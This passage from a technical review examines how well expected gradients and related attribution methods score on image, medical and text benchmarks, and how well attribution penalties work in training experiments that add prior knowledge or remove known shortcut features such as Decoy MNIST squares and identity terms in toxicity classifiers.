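Training often uses EG with a single reference per example, so the quality of that crude estimate matters too. Hesse and colleagues compared it with other methods on AlexNet, using ImageNet photographs and a heavily blurred copy of each photograph as the mask. Their signed metrics follow the score of the correct class, and the absolute ones follow the network's accuracy. Arrows show whether higher or lower is better:

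| Method (gradient evaluations) | Keep positive ↑ | Keep negative ↓ | Keep absolute ↑ | Remove absolute ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG (128) | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| EG (1) | 4.92 | 2.97 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
| Input gradient (1) | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Random ranking | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |

On the first metric, one-sample EG scores about a third of the way from a random ranking to IG, while the input gradient does no better than random. On the absolute metrics, the input gradient scores better than one-sample EG, which barely beats a random ranking on the last of them. A likely reason is the factor x − x′. When the reference is a single photograph, the pixels that differ most from it tend to get large attributions, whether or not they matter for the prediction. Averaging over many references removes this effect.

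The comparison shows how much attribution quality a developer loses by using one sample. It doesn't show that integrated gradients (IG) is the better method, because IG used 128 gradient evaluations and the other method used only 1.

### Comparisons on current image networks

Martino and Tschiatschek provide the broadest recent comparison. They test EG, IG, eight other established methods and their own method, FRInGe, on six networks and 1,001 ImageNet photographs. FRInGe follows a curved path towards an undecided prediction.

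 For EG they averaged eight references with 16 steps each. The mask was again a blurred copy of the photograph. These are the results for a small and a large network of the same design:

| Method | ResNet-18 insertion ↑ | ResNet-18 deletion ↓ | ResNet-152 insertion ↑ | ResNet-152 deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG | 0.398 | 0.165 | 0.596 | 0.296 |
| IG | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.587 | 0.324 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.682 | 0.215 |
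| Blur IG | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.704 | 0.206 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.265 |

EG and IG score similarly on all six networks. EG has the better deletion score on all six and the better insertion score on three, but the 95% intervals overlap in every case. SmoothGrad and Blur IG beat EG on both metrics on every network. Another metric also accounts for whether the size of the attributions matches the gain in confidence as pixels return. On this metric, EG scores below IG on all six networks, and FRInGe has the highest score among the established methods on five.

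The choice of mask probably influenced this ranking. The test replaces pixels with blurred ones, and Blur IG integrates along a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that this similarity may favour Blur IG. They also tuned FRInGe for each network on a subset of the benchmark images, using an objective that included insertion and deletion scores, so its lead over EG on those two metrics is partly a result of tuning.

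Eight references is also a small sample. The same 128 gradient evaluations could instead cover 128 references, with one random position each. This gives a less noisy estimate unless the variance along a single line is more than 15 times the variance between references. EG might therefore have scored better with the same number of evaluations, though not necessarily as well as SmoothGrad.

In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) question the equal weights in EG's average. For each reference, they compute IG and count how many of the top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the network's output. References that need fewer pixels get more weight. On seven image networks, the weighted average had deletion scores 19% to 36% lower than the equal average (for example, 0.037 instead of 0.057 on ResNet-101). The weighted average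 took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 for the equal average.

Masking determines the weights, so a better score on a masking test is not surprising. The overlap between the top-ranked pixels and a hand-drawn outline of the object is more independent evidence. It rose on all seven networks, by 12% on average. However, what Tran and colleagues call EG is an average over six artificial references: a black image, a white one, two plain colours taken from the photograph, and two images of random noise. Their result shows that some of these references are worse than others, but not that weighting would help as much when all references are real photographs.

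Their results also conflict with those of Martino and Tschiatschek. Averaged over the seven networks, SmoothGrad had a worse deletion score (0.080) than the equal-weight method (0.058), but in the other benchmark SmoothGrad beat EG on all six networks. The two studies used different references, masks and images, and any of these differences could have reversed the order. A ranking of attribution methods from one masking benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank in another setting.

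### Medical images with annotated regions

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* compares references on pressure recordings from the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans. Experts had marked the diseased region in each image, and one measure is the share of the attribution that falls outside it. EG used 50 random training images, and the counterfactual references were healthy versions of the same image from a generative model, here a variational autoencoder:

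| Reference | Pressure recordings ↓ | Chest X-rays ↓ | Brain scans ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image (IG) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| 50 training images (EG) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 healthy training images (EG) | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual (IG) | 72% | 88% | 61% |

EG did slightly better than a black reference on the pressure recordings and clearly worse on the brain scans. The background of a brain scan is black, so a black reference gives it no attribution, while EG spreads attribution wherever two patients' heads differ in shape. This probably explains much of EG's worse result on the scans. Drawing EG's references only from healthy patients hardly helped, which suggests that a good reference for these images must resemble the particular patient. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals instead of using one also made little difference.

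These figures measure how well attributions agree with experts, which can differ from how well they describe the model. If a classifier detects a disease from a mark in the corner of the X-ray, an attribution that correctly highlights the corner scores badly. One experiment avoided part of this problem by using images where the answer was known. The researchers implanted tumour-shaped objects in healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them, so the untouched scan was an exact counterfactual. Attribution quality fell steadily as they moved the reference from that scan towards a black image.

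They also ran masking tests but decided not to rely on them. The results changed depending on whether they filled the masked areas with the image's mean, the midpoint of its range, or the average healthy image. As a check, they took the attributions from the black reference and set everything outside the diseased region to zero. This map should score well if masking measures medical relevance, but it did not do so consistently. Either the classifier uses information outside the region or it does not handle masked images reliably, and the experiment does not show which.

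### When masked inputs are unlike real data

A photograph with thousands of scattered pixels greyed out or blurred resembles nothing in the training set. When this masking lowers the network's output, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may just handle such images badly. A 2019 procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR) is meant to eliminate the second cause by masking the top-ranked features in every image and training a new network on the masked dataset. The more accuracy drops, the better the attribution method scores. Many popular methods did no better than random rankings on this test.

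Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace this result partly to features with negative attributions. Suppose cars and trucks both have visible wheels, but a network treats wheels as stronger evidence for trucks. ROAR removes the wheels from pictures of trucks, where their attribution is positive, and leaves them in pictures of cars, where it is negative. Wheels now identify cars perfectly. The new network learns this, so its accuracy stays high even though the attributions were right.

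To fix this, they keep the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retrain only the network's last layer. Freezing the other layers keeps the test closer to the original model and can be 100 times faster than full retraining. In tests on three small image datasets, IG consistently beat SmoothGrad and the input gradient. They then included EG in tests on ImageNet, where methods with an explicit reference generally did better on ResNet-50 than those without one.

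On Swin-T, a transformer network, IG was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight line from the reference to the input, as they do for f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0). The slope is zero everywhere on that line, so neither feature gets any attribution. EG can avoid this failure by using other references. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, it attributes −½ to each feature.

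### Why a good score does not guarantee a good penalty

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the features. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the scores unchanged but multiplies a squared penalty by a hundred. Training also uses the derivatives of the attributions with respect to the weights, which no masking test measures. In the ReLU examples above, the sampled attributions were correct on average, but the computed derivative had the wrong sign.

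An attribution method can score poorly on these tests and still be useful as a training penalty. One-sample EG barely beat a random ranking on one of the AlexNet metrics, yet training with one sample was enough to smooth the attributions of Erion and colleagues' image networks. The tests also measure only how well a method describes a network trained without the penalty. The penalty steers training towards weights that make the attributions small, and the method may describe the resulting network less well.

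## Training experiments that build in prior knowledge

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients (EG) as a training penalty in three experiments, each based on a different belief about how attributions should relate to one another. The beliefs were that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions, that related genes should have similar attributions, and that a few features should receive most of the total attribution. Later work has drawn prior knowledge from other sources, such as facts about each feature or the output of a large language model.

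All of this work measures whether the penalised network predicts better, but a gain can have several causes. Almost any penalty reduces overfitting to some degree, extra training may help by itself, and a penalty on plain input gradients might work as well as one on EG. The comparison networks therefore matter as much as the main result. The designers of these methods also ran nearly all the tests themselves, on tasks they chose, so the results are average gains on those tasks and may not carry over to others.

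### Smooth attributions across an image

The pixel penalty adds up the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. If φᵢ,ⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, the penalty is

Ω_pixel = Σ over images, Σ over i, j of ( |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ| )

Image researchers call this sum the total variation. For a map of four pixels with the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1), only the two vertical pairs differ, each by 2, so the penalty is 4. If the same values are scattered, with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), all four pairs of neighbours differ by 2 and the penalty doubles to 8.

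Erion and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and VGG16, a standard image network, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. To imitate the difference between training data and real use, they added random noise to the test images and measured accuracy as the noise increased. They compared networks with the penalty on expected gradients, networks with the same penalty on input gradients, and networks with no penalty, training each kind five times from different starting weights.

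On CIFAR-10, the network with the EG penalty was more than twice as accurate as the unpenalised one at high noise levels, and the gradient penalty gave no comparable protection. But accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85, which more than doubled the number of mistakes. The drop was this large because the rule for choosing the penalty weight allowed a loss of up to 10%. Erion and colleagues report in the supplement to their preprint that with a stricter limit of 1%, accuracy on clean images fell only from 0.930 to 0.925. The gain in robustness was then modest, and the gradient penalty did about as well.

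The CIFAR-10 results thus favor EG over plain gradients only if a developer is willing to lose a lot of accuracy on clean images. Even then, the comparison is rough because the candidate penalty weights were a factor of ten apart, so networks trained with the two penalties can lose quite different amounts of accuracy under the same limit. Comparing their robustness at equal accuracy on clean images would be fairer. None of the comparison networks was trained on noisy images, the simplest way to prepare a network for noise.

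Accuracy fell less on MNIST, from 0.9925 without a penalty to 0.9888 with the gradient penalty and 0.9836 with the EG penalty. For robustness on MNIST, the EG penalty was far better than the gradient penalty according to the published article, but the two did similarly according to the preprint's supplement.

Erion's doctoral thesis, *New AI Frameworks for Real-World Clinical Prediction* (2021), reports a further test on MNIST that separates the effects of EG's components. It compares an unpenalised network with five penalised ones. Two penalised input gradients, one of the raw scores and the other of the log probabilities. The third used Integrated Gradients (IG) with a black reference and ten fixed positions on the line between the reference and the input. The fourth differed only in choosing the ten positions at random, and the fifth used ordinary EG, with ten random training images as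 references. For each method, Erion kept the smoothest network whose accuracy was within 1% of the best unpenalised network's.

The gradient penalties and the IG penalty made the network slightly more robust to noise. The two penalties that used random positions made it much more robust, and they worked equally well. Most of the benefit therefore came from the random positions, and using many references added nothing. This is probably because a network can learn smooth attributions at ten fixed positions while remaining rough between them, whereas random positions eventually cover the whole line.

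Using many references did change the attribution maps. Only the maps from ordinary EG marked blank areas that matter, such as the empty centre of a 0. This difference comes from the attribution method, because black pixels always get zero attribution when the reference is black, whatever the network does. The EG maps of the unpenalised network marked the same blank areas, but with more noise.

For ImageNet, Erion and colleagues took a trained VGG16 network and trained it further with the penalty. Its top-1 accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9%, and then to 67.4% after about 60,000 more steps with twice the penalty weight. The attribution maps became clearer, including those made with IG and plain gradients, which the penalty had not targeted. This suggests that the penalty changed the network itself and not just its EG attributions. But Erion and colleagues judged the maps by eye on a few photographs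 and did not report how robust these networks were to noise.

### Similar attributions for related genes

The second experiment replaces the grid of pixels with a graph of genes. Let Wᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between genes i and j, and let φ̄ᵢ be the average size of gene i's attribution over all samples, ignoring its sign. The penalty is

Ω_graph = Σ over pairs i, j of Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

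If two genes have a connection of strength 0.5 and average attributions of 4 and 2, they add 0.5 × (4 − 2)² = 2 to the penalty. They add nothing if both averages are 3. Because the averages ignore signs, this is true even if activity in one gene raises the output and activity in the other lowers it.

Erion and colleagues used data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The network received a patient's gene activity and the identity of a drug, and predicted the drug concentration that kills half of the patient's tumour cells. The 30,816 samples cover nearly every combination of 218 patients and 145 drugs. All samples from one patient went into the same part of the data, so the test measured predictions for new patients, but the test set contained only about 44 people. The gene graph came from HumanBase, a database of gene interactions in different tissues.

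The network with the graph penalty explained a larger share of the variance in drug response (R²) than a plain network (p = 0.002 over ten retrainings on new random splits). The gain was small in absolute terms, since the chart comparing all the methods covers only R² values from 0.34 to 0.40.

The controls are the best part of this experiment:

| Network | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EG penalty, real gene graph | Plain network | Better, p = 0.002 |
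| EG penalty, random graph | Plain network | No significant difference, p = 0.23 |
| Uniform penalty on all EG attributions | Plain network | No significant difference, p = 0.12 |
| Extra training without a penalty | Plain network | No significant difference, p = 0.76 |
| EG penalty, real gene graph | Graph convolutional network | Better, p = 0.004 |

(The p-value for extra training is from the preprint. Erion gives 0.48 for this control, which leads to the same conclusion.)

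The random graph had as many connections as the real one, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which genes are related. Applying the same graph penalty to plain gradients did not significantly outperform the plain network, which favours EG. The graph also helped a linear model when the penalty acted on its coefficients, so the graph is useful without EG too.

The experiment has some weaknesses. With ten runs, a control can provide some benefit without differing significantly from the plain network, so a direct test of the real graph against the random one would be more convincing. The ten splits also reuse the same 218 patients, so a t-test that treats them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The graph convolutional network, which builds the gene graph into its architecture, had only one graph layer because a larger version did not fit into the graphics cards'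 memory.

Erion and colleagues also checked whether the genes most important to the network made biological sense. After training, the graph penalty was nearly a hundred times lower than in the plain network. The top genes were significantly concentrated in about 155 known gene sets, many of them relevant to leukaemia, compared with two for the plain network. The penalty makes this concentration likely even if the network has learned no more about the biology. A plain network can rely on one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, while the penalty spreads importance across the group, so its genes rise in the ranking together and show up as a gene set. The better predictions for new patients are stronger evidence, because the penalty does not produce them automatically.

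### A few important features

The third penalty favours networks that rely on few features. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how unequally a country's income is distributed. For p features with average attributions φ̄₁, …, φ̄ₚ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

and the penalty is Ω_sparse = −2G, so that training raises G. For the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0), the first feature differs by 1 from each of the other three, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 6. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so G = 0.75, the highest possible value for four features. If all four attributions are equal, G = 0.

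Erion and colleagues' printed formula for the penalty divides by n, the number of samples, when it should divide by p. This mistake does not affect training, because it only multiplies the penalty by a constant, which the choice of λ compensates for.

The more common way to make a model sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. Erion and colleagues object that it rewards shrinking values as well as having fewer nonzero ones. If one feature has the value w and the rest have zero, the L1 penalty is w. If all p features have the value w/(2p), the penalty is only w/2, even though the model now uses every feature. The Gini coefficient correctly rates the first case as sparser, giving it (p − 1)/p and the second 0.

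The data came from a US health survey of 13,000 patients. It had 35 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, which were encoded as 118 features. The task was to predict who would still be alive ten years later. To simulate a shortage of data, Erion and colleagues trained on only 100 patients, chose the penalty weight on another 100 and tested on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

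The EG-based Gini penalty gave the most accurate predictions on average. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. Erion and colleagues report the comparisons as t statistics, the average difference divided by its standard error. With 200 paired repetitions, a t statistic also gives a rough estimate of how often the Gini penalty won, if the differences follow a normal distribution. The third column contains these estimates, which are not in the paper:

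| Alternative | t for AUC | Estimated share of repetitions won by the EG-based Gini penalty | t for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 62% | 16.0 |
| Sparse group lasso on all weights | 5.5 | 65% | 14.7 |
| L1 on EG attributions | 11.5 | 79% | 34.0 |
| Gini on input gradients | 15.1 | 86% | 12.6 |
| L1 on input gradients | 18.3 | 90% | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 94% | 45.8 |

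(The sparse group lasso also penalises the weights that leave each feature as a group, which encourages the network to drop whole features.)

The lead over an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights is statistically clear but modest. With a single sample of 100 patients, the L1 penalty would give the better model in nearly four cases out of ten. The lead over no penalty is much larger.

The table also shows that EG and the Gini coefficient both contribute to the result. The network did clearly worse with an L1 penalty on EG attributions, or with a Gini penalty on plain gradients, than with the combination of EG and Gini. It also did worse with either of these than with an L1 penalty on the weights. Adding an L1 term to the Gini penalty made no significant difference.

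The sparsity results deserve less weight because sparsity was measured by the Gini coefficient of the attributions, which the penalty maximises. All 200 repetitions also draw on the same survey, so they can show an average advantage only for this dataset and sample size. The method was compared only with other neural networks, although a sparse linear model would have been a natural comparison with 100 patients and 118 features. Hesse and colleagues later repeated this experiment, the only one of the three with results from another group.

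### Importance learned from facts about the features

Using a gene graph or a rule about neighbouring pixels requires someone to know in advance how attributions should be related. *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, 2019) uses a second model to learn this instead. The paper comes from the same laboratory as EG and uses EG as its attribution method.

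The approach needs a short list of facts mᵢ about each feature i. For a gene, these might include whether it regulates other genes and how often it mutates in cancer. A second model g turns the facts into a predicted importance, and the main network minimises

task loss + λ · Σ over inputs x, Σ over i of |EGᵢ(x) − g(mᵢ)|

Training alternates between one step for the main network and one step for g. The model g learns which kinds of features are useful to the main network, and the penalty then steers the main network towards other features of the same kind.

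The predicted importance g(mᵢ) is the same for every patient, but by completeness, the sum of a patient's attributions determines that patient's prediction. A network that matched the predicted importances exactly would therefore make the same prediction for everyone. A useful network can satisfy the penalty only in part, and some of the penalty's effect may be to pull predictions closer together. A control with meaningless facts is therefore important, because it would have this effect too.

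Weinberger and colleagues included such a control in both of their medical experiments. One predicted the level of amyloid-β, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The other predicted how the cells of 217 leukaemia patients respond to the drug dasatinib. These are the mean squared errors and their standard errors over five splits of the data:

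| Network | Alzheimer's | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.938 ± 0.106 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.838 ± 0.070 |
| Gene facts as additional inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.158 ± 0.117 |
| Learned importance, random facts | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.915 ± 0.079 |
| Learned importance, real facts | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.786 ± 0.065 |

With real facts, the errors were about 14% and 16% lower than with the plain network, but only 9% and 6% lower than with a simple L1 penalty. Random facts gave little or no benefit, so the content of the facts seems to matter. But there were only five splits, and the standard error ranges overlap. The table omits the differences within each split, which may be more consistent than these ranges suggest.

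The method looked most impressive on an artificial task, in which a network had to separate two interlocking half-moons of points after training on only 200 of them. Two features gave a point's position, and up to 1,000 others were noise. The network with the learned importance was far less sensitive to the noise features than a plain one. However, the facts supplied about each feature were its mean and standard deviation, and these were nearly enough to identify the two useful features, because all the noise features came from the same distribution and the useful ones did not.

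This approach also lets researchers examine why a feature is important. Weinberger and colleagues applied EG to the second model in the leukaemia experiment and found that the model predicted high importance mainly for genes whose activity is closely connected with that of many others. Mutations also noticeably affected the predicted importance of a few genes. Both findings agree with what cancer researchers already suspected.

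### Word importance from a language model

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses prior knowledge from a large language model to train a much smaller one. The small model sorts short requests by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm or asking about an existing one. The paper finds that common attribution methods give high scores to the same words in similar classes. For example, the word "alarm" fits both of these classes, so it does not help tell them apart.

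The remedy is to show the large model the request together with the list of all classes. The procedure then hides random words and records how the probability of the correct class changes, and a linear regression converts these changes into a score for each word. With the list included, "check" should score higher than "alarm" in a request to check an alarm. The final prior combines these scores with scores from LIME, an older method that also hides words, and with IG attributions from an earlier copy of the small model. The penalty is the squared distance between this prior and the small model's own IG attributions. It therefore sets a target for every word, as Liu and Avci did, and does not use EG.

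These are the accuracies on three collections of requests, with five training examples per class:

| Source of the prior | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56% | 74.04% | 87.99% |
| IG from the small model | 77.04% | 79.09% | 89.58% |
| Class-aware scores from the large model | 76.57% | 78.83% | 89.20% |
| All three sources | 79.09% | 78.63% | 89.69% |

The large model added little. On Banking77, IG attributions from the small model alone did better than the combination, and on Clinc150 they provided nearly all of the gain. Those attributions come from a copy of the same model trained on the same examples, so they contain no outside knowledge. Some of the benefit may come from having any reasonable target for the attributions. A control with random word scores, like the random facts of Weinberger and colleagues, would test this, but the results tables include neither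 such a control nor error bars.

The gains were larger on requests with misleading keywords. With all the training data for Banking77, accuracy on these requests rose from 70.29% to 84.97%, while accuracy on ordinary requests rose from 92.63% to 93.51%. But the misleading keywords came from the paper's class-aware scores, so this test favours a model trained on those scores. IG alone, which did not use them, still reached 77.91%.

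### The same evidence in a transformed image

If someone flips a photograph of a motorcycle, the pixels that matter should move with the motorcycle. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, turn this into a penalty that needs neither an expert nor a language model. If A(x) is the attribution map for image x and t is a flip, rotation or similar transformation, the condition is

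A(t(x)) ≈ t(A(x))

Jiao and colleagues argue that gradient-based maps are unsuitable for this purpose, because two maps can agree even when the network relies on different evidence. They instead use a search that divides the image into 16 regions, starts from a black image and repeatedly restores the region that best supports the prediction. The search stops when the restored regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The ordered list of regions becomes the target for the transformed image. At each step, the matching region should score higher than every other remaining region by a set margin, and the penalty grows with any shortfall. The penalty excludes images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, as well as those for which the search has to restore too much of the image.

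Matching the order of the regions as well as the final set raised accuracy on noisy images from 45.5% to 53.1% and left accuracy on clean images about the same.

The method targets geometric transformations, but its gains on them were small. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, gained 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points in average accuracy on cropped, rotated, distorted and rescaled ImageNet photographs, and lost 0.12 and 0.30 points on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on cropped and rotated images, so its average gain came from the distorted and rescaled ones.

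Results for a vision transformer were better. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings, it reached 40.9% accuracy, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1% with the best rival method. Jiao and colleagues also state that this network became more robust to geometric transformations, but give no accuracy figures to support this.

They report much larger improvements in the attributions. For the vision transformer, for example, the overlap between the important regions before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27. But they measured this with the same search that the penalty uses, just as the survival experiment measured sparsity with the quantity that its penalty maximises. When the search was used to find the important region, the region overlapped with the labelled object in 89% of images after training, up from 82%, but with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based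 attribution method, the rate stayed at about 86%.

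## Training experiments with a known misleading feature

A known shortcut lets researchers check whether a trained network uses the right evidence, which they cannot do when the penalty expresses a general belief, such as that related genes matter about equally. They plant a shortcut feature in the training data, or find one already there, and mark it as irrelevant. They then train one network with a penalty on the marked feature's attribution and another without it. They test both on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so a network that relies on it makes mistakes.

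Most of these experiments penalise input gradients or other attributions. Only one of the studies below used expected gradients (EG), and only on two tasks, so there is little direct evidence on EG.

### Grey squares beside digits

The standard test with a known misleading feature is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255) and a 9 has a dark one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. Their small network reached 96% test accuracy on digits without squares. Trained on digits with squares, it reached 99.6% on the training set but only 55% on the test set. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about the digits' shapes but was often misled by the squares.

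To correct this, they used a table A with a 1 for every pixel that is irrelevant in a given image and a 0 elsewhere. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ · Σ over images n, Σ over pixels d of ( Aₙ,d · ∂sₙ/∂xₙ,d )² + weight decay

where sₙ is the sum of the log probabilities of all ten digits for image n. The penalty acts only on the marked pixels and leaves the network free to use the rest. With the squares marked in every training image, test accuracy returned to the 96% of ordinary digits. The weight decay was the same with and without the marks, so it can't explain the difference.

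Input-gradient penalties can fail if a network's function is flat at the data points and steep between them. In Decoy MNIST, the square has ten possible shades, so a network could rely on it and avoid the penalty only if its function were flat at all ten shades and changed between them. That would be hard to achieve. With a binary feature, the function would need to be flat at only two values, so Decoy MNIST is a mild test of this weakness.

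Ross and colleagues also joined flower measurements to tumour measurements, so that either set predicted the label. An unpenalised network was 92% accurate on average, but only 81% when they removed the four flower features from the test data. Networks with a penalty on those features had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

Developers usually choose the penalty weight λ by accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this favours networks that use it. Ross and colleagues therefore advise balancing the penalty against the task loss. On their data, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

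### Identity words in comment moderation

Liu and Avci trained a classifier on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic, and it learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity. To remove this shortcut, they penalized the squared Integrated Gradients (IG) attribution of each word on a list of identity terms.

For the test, they filled templates such as "I am …" and "I hate …" with different identity words. The template alone determines the correct label, so a fair classifier should make equally many mistakes for every word. They measured the false positive gap by taking the difference between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate, and adding up the absolute values. The false negative gap is analogous. F1 combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of alarms that were correct, and AUC measures how well the classifier ranks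 toxic sentences above harmless ones:

| Training | F1, Wikipedia ↑ | AUC, templates ↑ | False positive gap ↓ | False negative gap ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity words | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One token in place of all identity words | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IG penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| IG penalty added after ordinary training | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

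The penalty nearly eliminated both gaps and slightly improved performance on ordinary comments, though training took about thirty times as long. The predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as the 0.144 for "I am straight". Replacing all identity words with one token also closed the gaps, but it discarded information that the classifier needed for real comments. This comparison supports using a soft penalty rather than deleting the feature.

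The gaps after token replacement are exactly zero, which suggests that every identity word in the templates was also on the list. The test therefore provides no evidence about identity words missing from the list. Liu and Avci acknowledge that someone has to write the list by hand, and that the penalised classifier also ignores identity words used as insults.

Another experiment used the opposite penalty, which pulled the attributions of known swear words towards 1. This helped a lot when the network was trained on only 1% or 5% of the comments, and less with more data. With the smallest training sets, however, a simple rule that flagged any comment containing a listed swear word was more accurate than either network.

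### Colours and coloured patches

A grey square is easy to mark because it occupies its own pixels. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) also tested a shortcut that shares its pixels with the real evidence. In its Color MNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the test images have inverted colours.

Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), uses a different kind of attribution. At each layer, it splits the network's activations into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder, and the first part of the final score is the group's attribution. This requires only a forward pass through the network, so training doesn't need double backpropagation. For Color MNIST, they penalised the attributions of single pixels, which reveal colour but not shape, and left the contributions of groups of pixels free.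 These are the average test accuracies over thirty runs:

| Task | No penalty | CDEP | Input-gradient penalty | EG penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color MNIST | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

On Decoy MNIST, all three penalties worked, and expected gradients (EG) had no advantage over the simpler input gradient. On Color MNIST, the EG network did no better than guessing, and it reached 10% accuracy only when the penalty was so strong that the network predicted the same class for every image.

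Completeness explains this result, because a penalty that pushes every pixel's attribution to zero also pushes the output towards a constant. EG doesn't give groups of pixels a separate attribution that the penalty could leave out. On the advice of EG's developers, Rieger and colleagues also tried penalising differences between the attributions of a pixel's red, green and blue values, again without success. That penalty isn't zero even for a network that ignores colour. For example, if a network adds up the three values, all the attribution for a red pixel compared with a black one goes to the red value.

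CDEP's accuracy of 31% is the best result, but far below that of a network that recognises shapes. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to greyscale would have solved the task completely. They used the task to measure reliance on colour, not as a practical problem.

The most realistic experiment in the CDEP paper used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, about a tenth of them malignant. Roughly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do, so an ordinary network learns that a patch means no cancer. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.89 for CDEP. Removing all images with patches from the training data gave 0.88, so CDEP was only slightly better than the simplest remedy.

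The input-gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but memory limits forced small batches and a low learning rate and prevented a wide search for good settings. Rieger and colleagues did not run EG on the skin images because they found it too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues attribute these problems to errors in the re-implementation.

The skin data also include no images of a cancer with a patch beside it, so they cannot show whether a network that relies on patches would miss such a cancer, which would be the most dangerous mistake. Removing the patches from the test only shows how well the network does without the shortcut.

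### Six methods under one protocol

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks and settings differ. Without a penalty, for example, accuracy on Decoy MNIST ranges from 55% to 79%. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested six methods under the same protocol, though EG was not among them. They also added the grey squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

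| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Squares, no correction | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% |

(Grad-CAM is an attribution method that produces coarse maps from a late layer of an image network. Influence functions estimate how training examples affect a prediction.)

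The penalty on input gradients, the oldest and simplest, was the only one to restore full accuracy on both tasks. Training on counterexamples came close without penalising any attribution. This method adds copies of the training images with the marked area altered, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Anyone with marked images could do this, so a gain should be credited to the attributions only if an attribution penalty does better.

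Friedrich and colleagues also replaced the correct marks with arbitrary ones. A method that relies on the marks being correct should then stop helping. On Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct marks and by 3.3 with arbitrary ones. CDEP raised it by 18.2 points with correct marks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so its success on this task seems to come mostly from a general effect of the penalty rather than from information about where the square is. For most penalties, marks that covered only part of the square worked almost as well as complete ones. With partial marks, counterexamples gave only a third of their usual gain, because the rest of the square remained in the altered copies.

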